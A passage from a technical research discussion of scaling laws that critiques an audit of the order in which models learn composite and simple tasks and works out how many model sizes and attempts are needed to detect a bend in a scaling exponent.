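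Pairs of models at first seemed to agree more often on the order in which they learned linked tasks (91%) than unrelated simple tasks (78%). The area under each accuracy curve measured how early a model learned a task. But every linked pair of tasks included a composite task, while the unrelated pairs contained only simple tasks. When the audit held the composite fixed and compared its components with other simple tasks, the advantage shrank to 3 percentage points, with a range from -4 to 9.

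Using the steepest rise as the measure changed the advantage from 28 points to -7. The 28-point advantage also depended on how the audit weighted the comparisons, because two-thirds of the linked pairs were based on a single pair of models. Weighting the linked pairs by the number of model comparisons behind them reduced the advantage to 2 points.

Some of the tasks were also poor tests of composition. Six of the 20 composites included an operation that did nothing, such as reversing a single letter. At one checkpoint, a model was right 81% of the time when asked for a word's first letter as a capital, but only 7% when asked for just the first letter. The audit attributes such gaps to stricter answer formats on the simple tasks. Multiplying the component scores would have predicted at most 7% for the composite, so component tests need the same answer format as the full task.

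The audit proposes that architecture and training together determine which parts of a task a model can learn and how quickly. It concludes that the released curves "cannot identify" this mechanism, because model size, data, checkpoint spacing and random seed all changed together. The audit concerns the order of learning during training, so it is not evidence for or against super-scaling. But it weakens any argument that uses these curves to show that composite skills emerge from their parts.

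*Coupled Scaling* also proposes a direct test but does not run it. Researchers would start with a small system where they can see exactly which parts of a task the network has learned. They would then train at least two kinds of network on two families of tasks, measure the networks' internal structure at small budgets, and use those measurements to predict results at larger budgets.

### How many models the tests need

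After n independent attempts at a success rate P, the standard error of F is approximately

sqrt((1 - P)/(nP)) / |ln P|

With 1,000 attempts, the standard error of ln(−ln p), where p is the success rate, is 0.04 at a success rate of 10%. It is lowest near 20% and rises to 0.10 at 90% and 0.14 at 0.1%. Chains should therefore be long enough that even the best models fail often.

Over a hundredfold range of sizes, a straight law might have a constant exponent of 0.5, while a gently bending one has an exponent that rises from 0.4 to 0.6, or by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size. If both curves start at a success rate of 11% and end at 80%, the straight law gives 50% at the middle size and the bending one gives 46%. If training had no random element, three sizes with about 2,200 attempts at each would be enough to detect the bend 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold.

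Training is partly random, and more attempts cannot remove that randomness. Suppose this randomness typically shifts F by 0.09, which is about 3 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, and sampling brings the total error to 0.1 per model. The table shows how many evenly spaced sizes, with one training run each, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the bend.

| Range of model sizes | Success at the two ends | Middle size, straight and bending | Sizes needed |
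|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 29% and 68% | 50% and 49% | More than 1,000 |
| 100-fold | 11% and 80% | 50% and 46% | 63 |
| 1,000-fold | 2% and 88% | 50% and 41% | 9 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.1% and 93% | 50% and 33% | 3 |

The range of model scales matters far more than the number of models, because doubling the range on a logarithmic scale makes the bend four times as large. The widest range also requires more sampling, since the smallest model needs about 11,000 attempts to keep its error at 0.1.

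Repeating runs at well-chosen sizes is more efficient than spreading them evenly. Over a hundredfold range, 24 runs would be enough if six used the smallest size, twelve the middle one and six the largest. But three sizes are too few to tell whether the exponent rises steadily or jumps, and no larger model is left for testing a prediction.

By the same calculation, a test on the seven PassUntil models could reliably detect a rise in the exponent only if it were at least about 0.5 across their 68-fold range. The strong acceleration reported on Dates may be large enough to detect, but a gentle one would not be. With the four Qwen3 models in the running-sum experiment, the exponent would have to rise by about 1.2.

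These estimates assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at one question are correlated. Suppose a test has 20 questions with 50 attempts at each, and results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 attempts then carry as much information as 64 independent ones, and the standard error at a 10% success rate rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 questions would carry only as much information as 67 independent ones. If none of this error cancelled between models, the thousandfold ladder would need about 40 sizes instead of 9.

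Giving every model the same questions cancels part of the error from question choice, because an unusually hard set mostly raises the whole line without bending it. But if questions improve at different rates, the bend still depends on which 20 questions the researchers chose. Similar questions add to the uncertainty, since 200 versions of one template may carry little more information than a few unrelated questions. When researchers estimate the uncertainty by resampling, they should therefore draw whole groups of related questions and keep each group's results at all model sizes together.

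### Reading the results together

*Coupled Scaling* recommends small pilot runs to estimate the noise before setting the size of the main experiment. It would leave a comparison unclassified if the final intervals are too wide, which is better than calling a line straight because the test could not detect a bend. It also notes that, on a single scale axis, changing the coefficient is equivalent to rescaling the resource. A later start therefore looks the same whether the task is harder or the models use their parameters less efficiently, and researchers can tell which only by comparing the full task with its separate steps.

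| Outcome | Chains of different lengths | Full task against the product of its steps | Larger models set aside | Separate questions and new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later start | Straight, parallel lines, log k above the single step | Equal at every size | Scatter around the line | Lines stay straight |
| Steeper line | Straight lines, with a gap that narrows steadily if only long chains are steeper | Equal if the steps are equally steep, otherwise a steady drift in F | Scatter around the steeper line | Lines stay straight with the larger exponent |
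| Real bend from a step | All lines bend together and the gap stays constant | Equal at every size | Beat the straight line by a growing margin | Bend remains, and the step shows it alone |
| Real bend from combining steps | Long chains bend more and the gap curves | Distance from the product changes unevenly with size | Beat the straight line by a growing margin | Bend remains, but the steps do not show it |
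| Artefact | Bend depends on scoring, guessing or the mix of questions | May differ because of averaging or answer format | May also beat the straight line | Bend disappears with separate questions, new seeds, corrected scores or a fixed recipe |
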